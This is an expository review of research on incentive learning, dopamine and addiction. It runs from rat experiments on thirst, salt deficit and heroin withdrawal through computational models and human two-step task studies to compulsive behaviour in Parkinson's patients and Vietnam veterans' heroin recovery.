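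Dickinson and Dawson called this process incentive learning. An animal learns how good an outcome is in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, tested the idea by making rats less thirsty. Before training, 32 rats drank a flavoured solution, half while thirsty and half after free access to water. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the solution. For the test, the lever no longer produced anything, and the researchers kept half of each group thirsty and let the others drink their fill of water.

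| State when first drinking the solution | State at the test | Presses at the test, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

Rats that were no longer thirsty pressed the lever less only if they had previously drunk the solution while not thirsty. Those without this experience pressed the most, though not reliably more than the thirsty rats. Once the lever produced the solution again, both groups that were not thirsty pressed less than the thirsty rats, relative to their earlier rates. The solution was therefore worth less to both groups, but the group without the earlier experience had to taste it while not thirsty to learn this.

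The lever might have mattered less than the chamber, which the rats had also come to associate with the solution. In a further experiment, 36 rats learned two actions, each for a different solution. They had drunk one solution while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When they were no longer thirsty, they performed less of the action that had produced the solution they had drunk while not thirsty. The chamber was equally associated with both solutions, so the rats must have used what they knew about each action.

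Habit does not easily explain the failure to adjust either, because the rats that adjusted had received the same training. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995) also replicated the effect with hunger in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. Rats that had learned to press for food while hungry kept pressing when they were less hungry, unless they had previously eaten the same pellets when less hungry.

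The classic devaluation test fits this pattern because its rats could learn that the pellets had become unpleasant before the lever returned. Dickinson has described a similar experience on holiday in Sicily, after eating watermelon in the afternoon and vomiting that evening from too much wine. The next morning Dickinson was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. The nausea began only when Dickinson saw the stalls, and tasting the fruit made Dickinson gag.

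### Heroin during withdrawal

Withdrawal might act like the sodium deficit in the rats, making the drug attractive the first time a user goes through withdrawal. Or it might act like thirst, so that the user has to learn what the drug does in that state. *The role of withdrawal in heroin addiction* (Hutcheson, Everitt, Robbins and colleagues, 2001) tested this in heroin-dependent rats. Withdrawal made the rats seek heroin more only if they had already taken heroin during an earlier withdrawal.

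According to the opponent-process theory, a dose is worth more during withdrawal because it relieves distress. These rats behaved as if they did not know this until they had taken heroin during withdrawal. Under the homeostatic model, an agent that could predict how heroin would change its bodily state would have sought more of it during its first withdrawal. The result counts against the assumption that rats can make that prediction without such experience.

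If the same is true of people, someone who becomes dependent on an opioid in hospital could feel very ill when the treatment stops but not crave the drug. A single dose that ended the illness might then create the craving. This would be learning from reward, since the dose would be more rewarding than any before it. But the experiment measured heroin seeking, not attraction to a cue, so a rat in its first withdrawal might still find a heroin cue more attractive than before.

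After that learning, a cue alone may bring the motive back. *Conditioned withdrawal drives heroin consumption and decreases reward sensitivity* (2006) reports an experiment in which dependent rats received naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors and brings on withdrawal, together with particular cues. These cues later led the rats to take more heroin. The rats also needed stronger electrical brain stimulation before they found it rewarding, a sign that the cues had made them less sensitive to reward. The cues had signalled withdrawal, not heroin, so they probably worked by recreating part of the state in which heroin was valuable.

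### Remembering saltiness as well as disgust

The salt rats adjusted without the experience that the thirsty and heroin-dependent rats needed. Robinson and Berridge explain this by incentive salience, which the brain computes afresh whenever the animal meets a cue. They draw on two older ideas, which *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) describes. In the 1970s Dalbir Bindra proposed that a cue takes on some of the motivational properties of the reward it predicts. In the 1980s Frederick Toates added that how strongly a cue motivates an animal depends on the animal's current state, just as food tastes better to a hungry animal. The κ model expresses this as a formula, but Dayan and Berridge concede that it describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it.

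Dayan and Berridge argue that the rats must have learned to associate the lever with saltiness, not just with something bad, because otherwise a sodium deficit could not have changed their response to that lever in particular. They call the process model-based because it predicts a particular outcome. It need not involve elaborate planning, since the rats only had to recall a taste and respond to it according to their current need.

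The simplest version goes back to Ivan Pavlov, who thought that a cue comes to stand in for the outcome by activating some of the same sensory brain areas. The cue replaces the outcome only partly. When another rat's arrival signals food, a hungry rat approaches and grooms that rat rather than trying to eat it.

Ordinary planning does not easily explain the salt result. A planner can predict that salt will follow the lever, but if it then judges salt by past experience, it will expect salt to be unpleasant. It needs some other way to work out that salt will be good now. That step seems not to require the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that researchers often link with planning. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 experiment in which rats without a neocortex still changed their response to salt cues when they became short of sodium.

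Rats often fail to use the same kind of knowledge when they choose actions. Dickinson and Balleine (1994) describe two processes in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*. In the first, cues associated with an outcome affect behaviour according to the animal's current needs, even if the animal has never had the outcome in that state. In the second, called incentive learning, the value an animal gives to the outcome of its own action changes only after it has experienced the outcome in that state. Evidence on dopamine supports this division. Dayan and Berridge report that drugs that block dopamine receptors weaken the effect of cues on behaviour but leave incentive learning intact.

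Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested another possibility in 2005. The rats' planning system might compute the right value for sugar water but treat it as uncertain because the state is new. Control would then pass to stored values, which are out of date. Drinking the sugar water while thirsty would make the planned value more certain and return control to planning. On this view, the thirsty rats had the information but did not act on it. The existing experiments do not rule this out, since a rat that lacks the information and one that gives it too little weight would press equally often.

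### Separate values for separate needs

A learner can also pass the salt test without predicting what comes next. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, give each type of reward its own stored value, learned by the temporal-difference rule. The agent multiplies each value by its current need and adds the results:

total value = need for salt × stored salt value + need for sugar × stored sugar value

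Suppose each lever delivers one unit of its own solution, so the salt lever has a stored salt value of 1 and a stored sugar value of 0, and the reverse holds for the sugar lever. If the need for salt is −1 and the need for sugar is 1, the salt lever is worth −1 and the sugar lever is worth 1. A deficit that raises the need for salt to 1 immediately makes the salt lever worth 1, without changing any stored value. The sugar lever is still worth 1, as in the experiment.

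The model needs the agent to track salt even while salt is useless to it. Millidge and colleagues assume that evolution built this in because salt is so important to the body. That is reasonable for salt, but the model has difficulty explaining the result with sugar solution. The same paper suggests that the brain tracks food and water separately. If rats did this for every drink, the action that brought sugar solution would have a high stored water value, and thirst should have made the rats prefer it at once. The model would need a further reason why they had not recorded the solution as a source of water.

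The model also weakens the argument that the salt rats must have used a map of which events follow which. They could have behaved as they did without one, as long as they had not combined their stored values into a single number before the deficit began.

### Near and distant outcomes

*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) explains both results by how soon the outcome was due. Byrnes, who studies motivation with future AI systems in mind, divides the brain into parts that learn during life and parts whose wiring is innate. The innate circuits, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, might contain a rule such as "if I am short of salt and about to taste it, that is good". These circuits cannot predict anything themselves, so they rely on predictions from the parts that learn.

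On this account, the brain makes two kinds of prediction. The first is a general estimate of how good a thought or plan is, learned from how well similar ones turned out. It can reach far ahead, which is why someone will check the spelling in a job application. The second kind predicts specific bodily events, such as tasting salt or feeling sick, and mostly fades when the event is more than a few seconds or steps away. The innate circuits can apply their rules only to these short-range predictions.

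In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds, and salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew. The lever therefore produced a strong prediction of salt, and the innate circuits responded favourably to that prediction once the rats were short of sodium. In the sugar-water experiment, a rat had to act, walk to the drinking place and open a flap. A prediction of drinking had mostly faded over those steps, so the rat relied on its general estimate, which could reflect thirst only if the rat had drunk the solution while thirsty.

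The best evidence for this comes from the flap that covered the food in Balleine's hunger experiments. Rats trained while hungry and tested while full pressed the lever often but did not go to the food. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry pressed slowly but went to the food often. Opening the flap therefore followed the rats' current hunger without any incentive learning, while pressing the lever did not. The smell of food behind the flap could explain this, but Byrnes cites a 1995 follow-up that tested the effect more systematically. In it, incentive learning had little effect on actions just before the outcome and more on earlier ones.

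A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas seems to contradict the account. They trained rats in a cage with salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt door, while the water door opened by itself. For the others, the arrangement was reversed. When the rats later became short of sodium, they pressed the lever more, even though they had not tasted salt in that state and would have had to walk to the door to drink. But rats whose lever had opened the water door pressed just as much as those whose lever had opened the salt door. Byrnes infers that the cage made the rats expect salt, which excited them, and that the lever was an obvious thing to press.

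This interpretation also fits Dickinson and Balleine's two processes, so the experiment does not favour Byrnes over them. A better test would keep the salt lever as a cue but deliver the salt several seconds after the lever retracts. Byrnes's account implies that a sodium deficit would then make the lever much less attractive.

In January 2026 Byrnes added that the account of short-range predictions was too simple, at least for people. After gagging on the watermelon, Dickinson would probably have felt queasy just thinking about eating another. Some bodily predictions must therefore be able to extend over a longer range after suitable experience.

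The heroin result is consistent with the account because seeking a drug takes several steps and because evolution is unlikely to have provided a rule that heroin is good during withdrawal. The result does not show which reason matters more.

### An old rule and a new want

Byrnes points out that the rats could have been slightly short of sodium now and then, and that some of their food probably tasted faintly salty. They might already have learned that saltiness is pleasant in that state and generalised to the 9% solution. Something similar seems to have happened in a 1996 experiment with sugar water, in which Shipley and Colwill used a more dilute solution and found that thirsty rats sought it straight away. Dickinson and Balleine confirmed the result and suggested that weak sugar water tastes like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty.

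Byrnes thinks this is less likely for salt. The rats would have had to generalise a long way, from a trace of salt in their food to a solution that had always disgusted them. But nobody has ruled it out. Researchers could raise rats on food without a noticeable salty taste, supply their sodium in a way that bypasses the mouth, and repeat the experiment.

Even if Byrnes's caveat is correct, the experiment refutes the idea that a cue's attraction is a single stored value unaffected by the state of the body. Such a value would have been negative at the first test and positive after the rats had tasted the salt with pleasure, but the rats did the opposite both times. This matters for models of addiction that treat a drug's attraction as a record of past rewards and surges, because a cue can become attractive even though every previous encounter gave the learner a reason to stay away.

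Some reward-based accounts are compatible with the experiment. A learner whose stored values depend on its bodily state could pass the test by generalising. A planning agent with an innate reward function that depends on need, as in homeostatic reinforcement learning, could also pass once it had learned that the lever signals salt.

Robinson and Berridge extend their result to addiction. They argue that if a brain state can turn disgust into 'wanting', it could make cues for pleasant drugs still more powerful, and could even make someone 'want' a drug they know to be unpleasant. The experiment suggests this is possible but does not test it. A sodium deficit makes salt attractive because the body needs salt, whereas a drug would have to create a similar attraction without that need. The heroin result is a reason for caution, because a strong bodily state did not increase drug seeking until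 the rats had learned what the drug did.

It is also doubtful that the rats acquired a new goal. They approached a lever that did nothing, which could have been an automatic response to a cue rather than an attempt to obtain something. Their heavy drinking that night is better evidence that they were pursuing salt, but by then they had tasted it and liked it. Even if they were already seeking salt when they first gnawed the lever, the want depended on the deficit and weakened when their sodium returned to normal. It is best described as an existing goal that the deficit activated, much as hunger makes people want breakfast each morning without giving them a new goal. The rats had learned during training that the lever signaled salt, and the tendency to seek salt when short of it was probably innate.

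## Laboratory tasks with people who use drugs

Experimenters can control what a rat learns about a lever, but people who use drugs come to the laboratory with years of experience of alcohol or cocaine. Researchers therefore often give them a new task and study how they learn it. In computational psychiatry, researchers fit a learning model to each person's choices and compare the fitted parameters between groups.

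### From choices to parameters

The model might be the temporal-difference rule, with a learning rate that can differ from person to person. A second parameter, β, sets how consistently a person chooses the option with the higher value. With two options, A and B:

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

If A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.4, someone with a β of 5 chooses A 73% of the time, and someone with a β of 1 chooses it 55% of the time. A computer searches for the parameters that make a person's actual choices most probable.

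Much of the human evidence on planning and addiction comes from the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and others introduced in 2011. In the first step, a participant chooses left or right. Left leads to a pair of blue symbols 70% of the time and to a pair of orange symbols 30% of the time, and right does the reverse. In the second step, the participant picks one symbol from the pair and either wins money or gets nothing. Each symbol's chance of winning drifts between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning.

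Suppose every value starts at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5 and a win counts as 1. A participant chooses left, lands on the orange pair, which rarely follows left, and wins. The value of the winning orange symbol rises to 0.75. A model-free chooser also credits the first choice, so the value of left rises to 0.75, assuming the full error passes back to the first step. A model-based chooser instead works out where each first choice is likely to lead.

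| First choice | Model-free value | Model-based value |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.75 | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675 |

The model-free chooser therefore favours left again, while the model-based chooser favours right, which usually leads to orange. Most people do some of both, so the model combines the two values:

overall value = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

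The weight w is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for a purely model-free chooser. In this example, a person favours right only if w is above about 0.71.

### Weaker planning in some groups

Voon, Derbyshire and colleagues (2014), in *Disorders of compulsivity*, gave the task to five groups and compared each group with three times as many healthy volunteers. The methamphetamine and alcohol groups had stopped using between a week and a year earlier.

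| Group | People | Average w | Average w of matched volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine dependence | 22 | 0.224 | 0.347 |
| Binge eating disorder with obesity | 31 | 0.242 | 0.343 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 32 | 0.239 | 0.333 |
| Alcohol dependence | 30 | 0.315 | 0.331 |
| Obesity without binge eating | 31 | 0.312 | 0.345 |

The first three groups had significantly lower weights than their volunteers, but the p-values were between 0.029 and 0.044, and a strict correction for five comparisons would have left none of these differences significant. The difference for methamphetamine is about half a standard deviation, so the two groups overlap heavily. In the worked trial, if both had a β of 4.8, someone with the volunteers' average w would repeat left about 65% of the time, and someone with the methamphetamine users' average w about 70%.

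The methamphetamine users also had a lower β in the second step (2.3 against 3.3). Because the formula multiplies β by the difference in value, a lower β could mean that they chose more erratically or that they cared less about winning money. The task cannot separate these explanations. The alcohol group updated second-step values more slowly after a win or a miss.

Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, looked for weaker planning in the general population by testing 548 people online and then another 1,413, who also answered questions about alcohol. Model-based learning was about 9% lower for each standard deviation increase in symptoms of alcohol addiction. A broader score for compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts, which drew on symptoms of addiction, eating disorders and obsessive-compulsive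 disorder, was associated with a 17% reduction. Anxiety and depression were not associated with lower model-based learning.

None of the symptoms was related to model-free learning, so a low w may reflect weaker planning rather than stronger habits. Gillan and colleagues add that the task's model-free score does not predict who will fail a devaluation test. They also noticed that some of the questionnaire items that best predicted weak planning, such as "I do not like puzzles", may just identify people who find the task dull.

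Studies of gains and losses are just as hard to interpret. In reversal learning, one option gives better outcomes until the experimenter switches which option is better. *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (Hogarth, 2020) reports that drug users learn which option is better at first as well as other people do, but have more trouble adapting to the switch. This could be because they are less sensitive to losses, have trouble changing their choices, or have stopped attending to the task. In another experiment, 127 student drinkers chose between points for alcohol and points for food. Those with more symptoms of alcohol use disorder chose alcohol more often, but delaying the alcohol or offering more food affected their choices just as much as it affected the others'.

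### Devaluation tests with drug users

If drug users rely more on habit, devaluing an outcome should change their choices less. Hogarth reviewed eleven tests of this prediction, and only three supported it. In several of the others, smokers earned points for tobacco and chocolate. The experimenters then devalued tobacco by letting them smoke, showing them health warnings or giving them a nicotine spray. The smokers chose tobacco less often in a test without feedback, and more dependent smokers adjusted as much as less dependent ones.

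The three positive results came from people dependent on alcohol, people dependent on cocaine, and the more dependent members of a group of smokers. All three studies used versions of a task in which participants learn which key to press when they see a picture of a fruit and are then told that some of the outcomes no longer earn points. The cocaine users who did poorly on this task adjusted normally in another, in which they had to avoid shocks and the experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist.

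Hogarth found that participants in all three positive studies also knew less about how the task worked. Someone who does not know which key produces which outcome cannot avoid the worthless outcome, whether or not they have a habit. These participants also tended to know less about which key went with which picture, the link a habit would need. A defender of the habit theory could argue that poor knowledge of outcomes is itself a failure of goal-directed learning, but Hogarth's explanation, that participants were less engaged or had general cognitive difficulties, better accounts for both gaps in knowledge.

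The eight negative results are weaker evidence than their number makes them seem. *Bad habits–good goals?* (Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2024) notes that laboratory tasks rarely produce habits in anyone. A test may therefore find no difference between groups because neither has formed a habit. Participants in all eleven tests also chose between two responses, and having such a choice tends to keep rats goal-directed. Hogarth replies that drug users have many alternatives outside the laboratory too.

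In Hogarth's tally of results from the two-step task, four of nine comparisons linked drug use or dependence to weaker planning or stronger model-free learning, though one of the four lost significance once researchers controlled for mental speed. None measured participants' understanding of the task.

### Choosing a drug in a bad mood

Hogarth argues instead that people with addictions pursue drugs as a goal, and that distress makes the drug seem more valuable. In one experiment, smokers learned to earn tobacco and food points, then smoked until they wanted no more. Those the experimenters put in a good mood chose tobacco less often than before. In the bad-mood condition, smokers who reported feeling worse chose tobacco more often, even though they had just smoked.

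The result is good evidence that these smokers were acting on how much they expected to want tobacco, rather than out of habit. A habit could respond to mood, since someone who has often smoked when miserable might reach for a cigarette without thinking. But these smokers had learned the key presses before the experimenters changed their mood, so they had never been rewarded for a press while miserable. The result is weaker evidence that low mood caused the increase, because the increase appeared only in people whose mood had worsened, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

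In a second experiment, drinkers read a gloomy or a cheerful statement before each choice between alcohol and food points. The gloomy statements made people who said they drank to cope choose alcohol more often. But Hogarth acknowledges that many studies have found no link between the severity of alcohol dependence and the effect of mood. Mood may therefore explain why some people use drugs, but not why some addictions are more severe than others.

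Heinz and others, in *Does compulsion explain addiction?* (2024), object that Hogarth treats habit and planning as separate systems, although they rely on overlapping brain areas. Giannone and colleagues likewise place behaviour on a continuum, and consider Hogarth's account to be as deterministic as the habit theory it opposes. These objections make it less plausible that addiction is entirely habit or entirely planning. But overlapping brain areas do not explain why dependent smokers give up tobacco points as readily as other smokers when tobacco loses its value.

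Researchers still disagree about whether habits become compulsive. In *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, Ersche (2024) argues that Heinz and colleagues exaggerate the differences between addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Heinz and colleagues had pointed out that people with the disorder act to relieve anxiety, whereas alcohol brings pleasure. Ersche answers that hoarding can also be rewarding. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025) responded in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*.

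A stronger defence of the habit theory is that most of these studies test the wrong habits. According to *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* (2026), participants usually form a new habit with pictures and rewards unrelated to their addiction. Someone could light cigarettes out of habit without learning a habit involving pictures of fruit any faster than other people do.

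### A task set in a bar

In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) used a task set in a virtual bar to look for a subtler form of habit. An agent that uses a successor representation stores how often it expects to visit each later state and, separately, how rewarding each state is. Suppose a woman leaving work expects to end up at home 80% of the time and at a bar 20% of the time. If home is worth 1 and the bar 2, leaving work is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 (ignoring discounting). If she learns that the bar is now worth 5, the value rises to 1.8 at once. But if she starts from the station and discovers that the train no longer goes to the bar, her stored expectation from work stays the same. She adapts to changed rewards as a planner would, but misses changed routes out of habit. The two-step task cannot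 detect this pattern because it mainly changes the rewards.

The researchers tested 260 high-risk and 260 low-risk drinkers online. On a questionnaire, 228 of the high-risk drinkers met the criteria for alcohol use disorder. Half of each group collected glasses of their favourite drink in a virtual bar, and the other half collected cash in a virtual apartment. Participants learned which of four paths was best. They then started partway along and found that a reward or a connection had changed, before choosing again from the beginning.

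Both groups adapted well to changed rewards and poorly to changed connections. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, high-risk drinkers relied on the successor representation no more than low-risk drinkers. In the apartment, the odds of adapting to a changed reward were about 73 times the odds of adapting to a changed connection, compared with about 9 times in the bar. In the best-fitting model, this difference reflected slightly more model-free choice in the bar, where the average weight on the successor representation was 0.63, against 0.69 in the apartment.

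Participants also found new rewards in places they had rarely visited, which an ordinary successor representation would miss. Musial and colleagues suggest that participants had built their map from the first few trials, when the task made them try every path. This explanation came after the results, and a planner that learns about rewards faster than about connections could behave similarly.

The study supports the idea that setting affects how drinkers choose, but not the idea that heavier drinkers are more habitual. It also does not isolate the effect of setting, because people in the bar played for drinks and people in the apartment played for cash. The researchers kept only participants who had learned the best path in every part of the task, which may have excluded some of the people with the greatest difficulties.

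### Whether weaker planning comes before drug use

Comparisons between users and non-users cannot show whether weak planning leads to drug use or results from it. In Voon's alcohol group, people who had been abstinent longer had a higher w. Planning may recover after people stop drinking, or better planners may stay abstinent longer. Children of alcoholic fathers are at increased risk themselves, but a study in Hogarth's review found no sign of weaker planning in them.

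*Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (Ebrahimi, Musial and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that followed young men for three years. Those with lower model-based control at the start increased how much they drank per binge more steeply. This suggests that weak planning can come before heavier drinking. But the men were already social drinkers, so earlier drinking could have affected their planning.

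Ebrahimi and colleagues followed 67 people with alcohol use disorder for up to a year. Participants did the two-step task at the start, then reported their drinking by smartphone and said every eight days whether they intended to cut down. Their w was unrelated to the severity of their disorder or to how often they intended to drink less, but it predicted whether they carried out that intention. In periods when they meant to cut down, estimated daily drinking was 2.5 grams of alcohol for the person with the highest w and 8.4 grams for the person with the lowest. The estimates are imprecise, but the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for working memory and reasoning. The difference was mainly in whether people drank at all on a given day.

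### How stable the parameters are

Researchers often check a model by simulating choices with known parameters and testing whether the fitting procedure recovers them. Ebrahimi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the true and recovered values of w. Musial and colleagues combined model-free learning with a planner that has separate learning rates for rewards and connections, and the correlations for those two rates were only about 0.6.

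Even a parameter that passes this check may vary from one day to the next. Some researchers have found low test–retest reliability for parameters of the two-step task. Low reliability tends to hide real relationships. If the reliability is 0.4 for w and 0.8 for a measure of drinking, a true correlation of 0.3 will appear as 0.3 × √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.17. A small study could easily miss a correlation of that size, and one that does find a significant effect is likely to overestimate it.

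Planning also depends on the stakes. *Impaired arbitration between reward-related decision-making strategies in Alcohol Users* (2025) compared 47 frequent drinkers with 34 non-drinkers. The non-drinkers planned more when the stakes were high, while the drinkers showed no significant change. A low w may therefore mean a person saw little reason to make the effort. Gillan's participants earned an average bonus of 54 cents, so their results are weak evidence of how carefully they would plan to get a drug or keep a job.

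### Whose goal the task measures

In the two-step task, the experimenter supplies the goal. The participant tries to win money, and w describes how much they use their knowledge of the task to do so. A person who wants heroin more than anything else could have the same w as someone who has never thought of taking it. Similarly, Ebrahimi's participants with a high w intended to drink less no more often than the others, but were better at doing so when they did intend it. The same ability might also help someone plan how to get alcohol.

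Tasks with real or symbolic drug rewards reveal more about what people pursue. When a smoker who gets no feedback chooses tobacco points less often after smoking, the best explanation is that the smoker represents tobacco as an outcome and acts to get it, which makes tobacco a goal. Someone who chooses the points just as often after smoking may still have that goal, because, as Pisupati and colleagues point out, a person can plan from memories of how good the drug used to be.

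These tasks do not show whether people want the drug for its own sake. Hogarth's experiments suggest that some people want relief from feeling bad and expect the drug to provide it, in which case the drug is a means to an old goal. Researchers could test this by offering something else that relieves distress equally well. If people still chose the drug, relief would be less likely to be their only goal. To find out whether wanting the drug for its own sake was a new goal, researchers would also need to know what people wanted before they first used it, which studies that recruit people after years of use cannot measure.

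## Patients and drug users observed outside the laboratory

Doctors who treat Parkinson's disease often know their patients before the patients start taking drugs that act on dopamine, so they can see whether the patients' interests change. The disease destroys dopamine neurons and makes movement slow and stiff. The main treatments are levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively.

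### Compulsive behaviour on dopamine medication

*Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (2019), a review for psychiatrists, describes Ms. A, who was diagnosed with Parkinson's at 51. Four to six months after she started the dopamine agonist pramipexole, her occasional casino trips with friends became longer and more frequent. Over the next two years her dose rose, and she gambled away $1 million, some of it from the family business. She stayed home from work to gamble online and bought scratch cards when she couldn't get to a casino or computer. She also ate large amounts of junk food, although she no longer enjoyed even her favourite dishes. She knew her behaviour was harmful. Within 10 to 14 days of stopping pramipexole, she felt like herself again and the urges to gamble and overeat had gone. Similar behaviour returned when she briefly tried another agonist. This recurrence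 is better evidence that the drugs were responsible than the first episode alone.

The same review summarises a survey of 3,090 medicated patients in the United States and Canada. Interviewers found at least one of the four disorders in 17.1% of patients taking an agonist and 6.9% of those not taking one. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found a similar gap in Luxembourg, 15.4% against 6.9%. These patients were not randomly assigned to their drugs, and doctors tend to prescribe agonists to younger patients, who are at higher risk anyway.

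A one-time survey also misses disorders that have passed or not yet begun. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol, 2018) followed 411 patients for up to five years. Among those with no disorder at the start, an estimated 51.5% of those who had ever taken an agonist developed a disorder within five years, compared with 12.4% of those who had never taken one. The 12.4% figure is very uncertain (range 4.8% to 30%) because few patients had never taken an agonist. The risk rose with both dose and length of treatment, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to the kind of patient who is prescribed an agonist.

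Some of these behaviours would have appeared without any drug. In *Evolution of impulsive–compulsive behaviors and cognition in Parkinson's disease*, 46.8% of patients reported at least one over four years, but so did 17.9% of people without the disease. Rates also vary widely between places. *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients* (Wang, Wei and Xiao, 2016) found a disorder in only 9 of 217 patients at a Shanghai clinic. Doses, screening methods and the number of nearby casinos could contribute to the variation. Embarrassment could also affect what patients report, since they and their relatives often disagree about whether there is a problem.

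Parkinson's disease alone does not seem to produce the behaviour. Two studies found that patients who had not yet started treatment had no more of these symptoms than healthy people. In *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework*, Fleury, Pirondini and colleagues (2026) point out that agonists can cause the same disorders in people who take them for restless legs or a pituitary tumour. The disorders are less common with restless legs than with Parkinson's, and Fleury and colleagues infer that damage from Parkinson's adds to the risk. However, doctors usually prescribe lower doses for restless legs, which could also explain the difference.

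The behaviour tends to start late. In one study in the 2019 review, 39% of patients on agonists developed a disorder within four years, after a median delay of 23 months. Among patients who received an agonist steadily through a skin patch, 8.5% developed one, after a median delay of four to five years. These delays suggest a gradual process such as learning or sensitization, but rising doses and worsening disease could also explain them.

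Corvol found that the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped taking agonists. In *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues, 2024), 53.8% of 78 patients with a disorder still had one after about four years. This outlook seems worse, but withdrawing the agonist was considered for only 19.2% of them, so the study mainly describes what happens when treatment continues. Stopping is hard because patients' movement gets worse, and some patients have a withdrawal syndrome with panic, depression and craving for the drug.

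### Creating an interest or amplifying one

Many patients who develop these disorders already had related tendencies. The 2019 review lists a personal or family history of gambling or alcohol problems among the risk factors, along with smoking and a taste for novelty. In a Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, affected patients more often had a history of such disorders and an impulsive personality. People may remember their past differently after a disorder develops, so assessments made before it are more convincing. Fleury and colleagues cite evidence that patients who later developed a disorder were already more drawn to novelty, more sensitive to reward and less sensitive to punishment.

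The behaviours also build on common interests such as food, sex and money. Ms. A had no history of serious gambling, but she had been to casinos and presumably enjoyed them. The drug seems to have turned a minor pleasure into something she put ahead of her work and savings. That is a large change in what she pursued, even though gambling was not new to her.

Brain stimulation provides a better example of an interest without precedent. In 2014 Mariska Mantione and others described a man whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the region of the nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never cared greatly about music and mostly listened to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch songs. Some months after the operation he heard Johnny Cash on the radio, was deeply moved, and from then on listened almost exclusively to Cash. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he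 went back to his old favourites. The reversals are hard to explain without the stimulation, although this is only one patient and people do sometimes discover a singer late in life. Even so, he wanted the music only after he had heard and enjoyed it. The stimulation may have turned an experience that would otherwise have meant little to him into a rewarding one.

### Why the patient gambles rather than craving the tablet

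Redish's surge model does not easily explain these patients' behavior. In the model, extra dopamine raises the value of whatever led to it. A patient who takes a tablet at breakfast and gambles in the evening gets the extra stimulation whether or not they gamble, so the tablet should become attractive rather than the slot machine. Something like this happens in roughly 3 to 5% of patients, who take more and more of their medication, crave it and feel wretched as it wears off. It occurs mainly with fast-acting drugs such as levodopa, which produce sharp peaks in dopamine. But few of the patients who gamble or shop compulsively misuse their medication in this way.

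Learning more from wins than from losses could explain the gambling. According to the 2019 review, untreated patients learn normally from punishment but poorly from reward, and agonists reverse this. If a game pays 1 on 40% of plays and costs 1 on the rest, the average loss is 0.2 per play, and a player who learns equally from wins and losses comes to value the game at about −0.2. With the same payoffs but a learning rate of 0.2 for wins and 0.1 for losses, the value settles at about +0.14, and the losing game looks worth playing.

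Alternatively, the drug could raise κ, the factor that multiplies the pull of a cue according to the state of the brain. After the patient stopped taking the drug, a falsely high value would stay in memory until the patient played again and learned from the losses, whereas κ would fall as the drug left the body. Ms. A's recovery within two weeks fits a raised κ better, unless she went on gambling during that time. She also ate more food while losing pleasure in it, which looks like 'wanting' without 'liking'. But gambling made her euphoric, so the reward from gambling may have increased too.

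The slow onset in Parkinson's patients resembles incentive sensitization in drug users. But sensitization is supposed to last for years after drug use stops, whereas many of these patients recover when treatment stops. If κ is responsible, its effect in those patients seems to depend on continued treatment.

### Soldiers who left heroin behind

The course of ordinary addiction provides a test of models in which a drug's value keeps rising, because they imply that heavy users should find it increasingly hard to stop. The best-known evidence against this comes from American soldiers in Vietnam, where heroin was cheap, pure and easy to find. The sociologist Lee Robins and others interviewed a sample of Army enlisted men who had returned in September 1971. About a third had tried heroin in Vietnam, and about a fifth said they had been addicted to it or another opiate there. Of those who had been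 addicted, only about 5% became addicted again within ten months of coming home, and about 12% within three years, including those who were addicted only briefly.

About half of the men used an opiate again after their return, but most of those users did not become addicted again.

Almost everything else in the men's lives changed at the same time. They left the war and the places where they had used heroin, and at home the drug was expensive, weaker and usually injected rather than smoked. The Army tested their urine before departure and kept back those who failed, so the men had to get through withdrawal before they could leave. Many had never used heroin before Vietnam and might never have done so as civilians. The study cannot show which change mattered, and its recovery rate may not apply to people who become addicted where they live and have to stay there.

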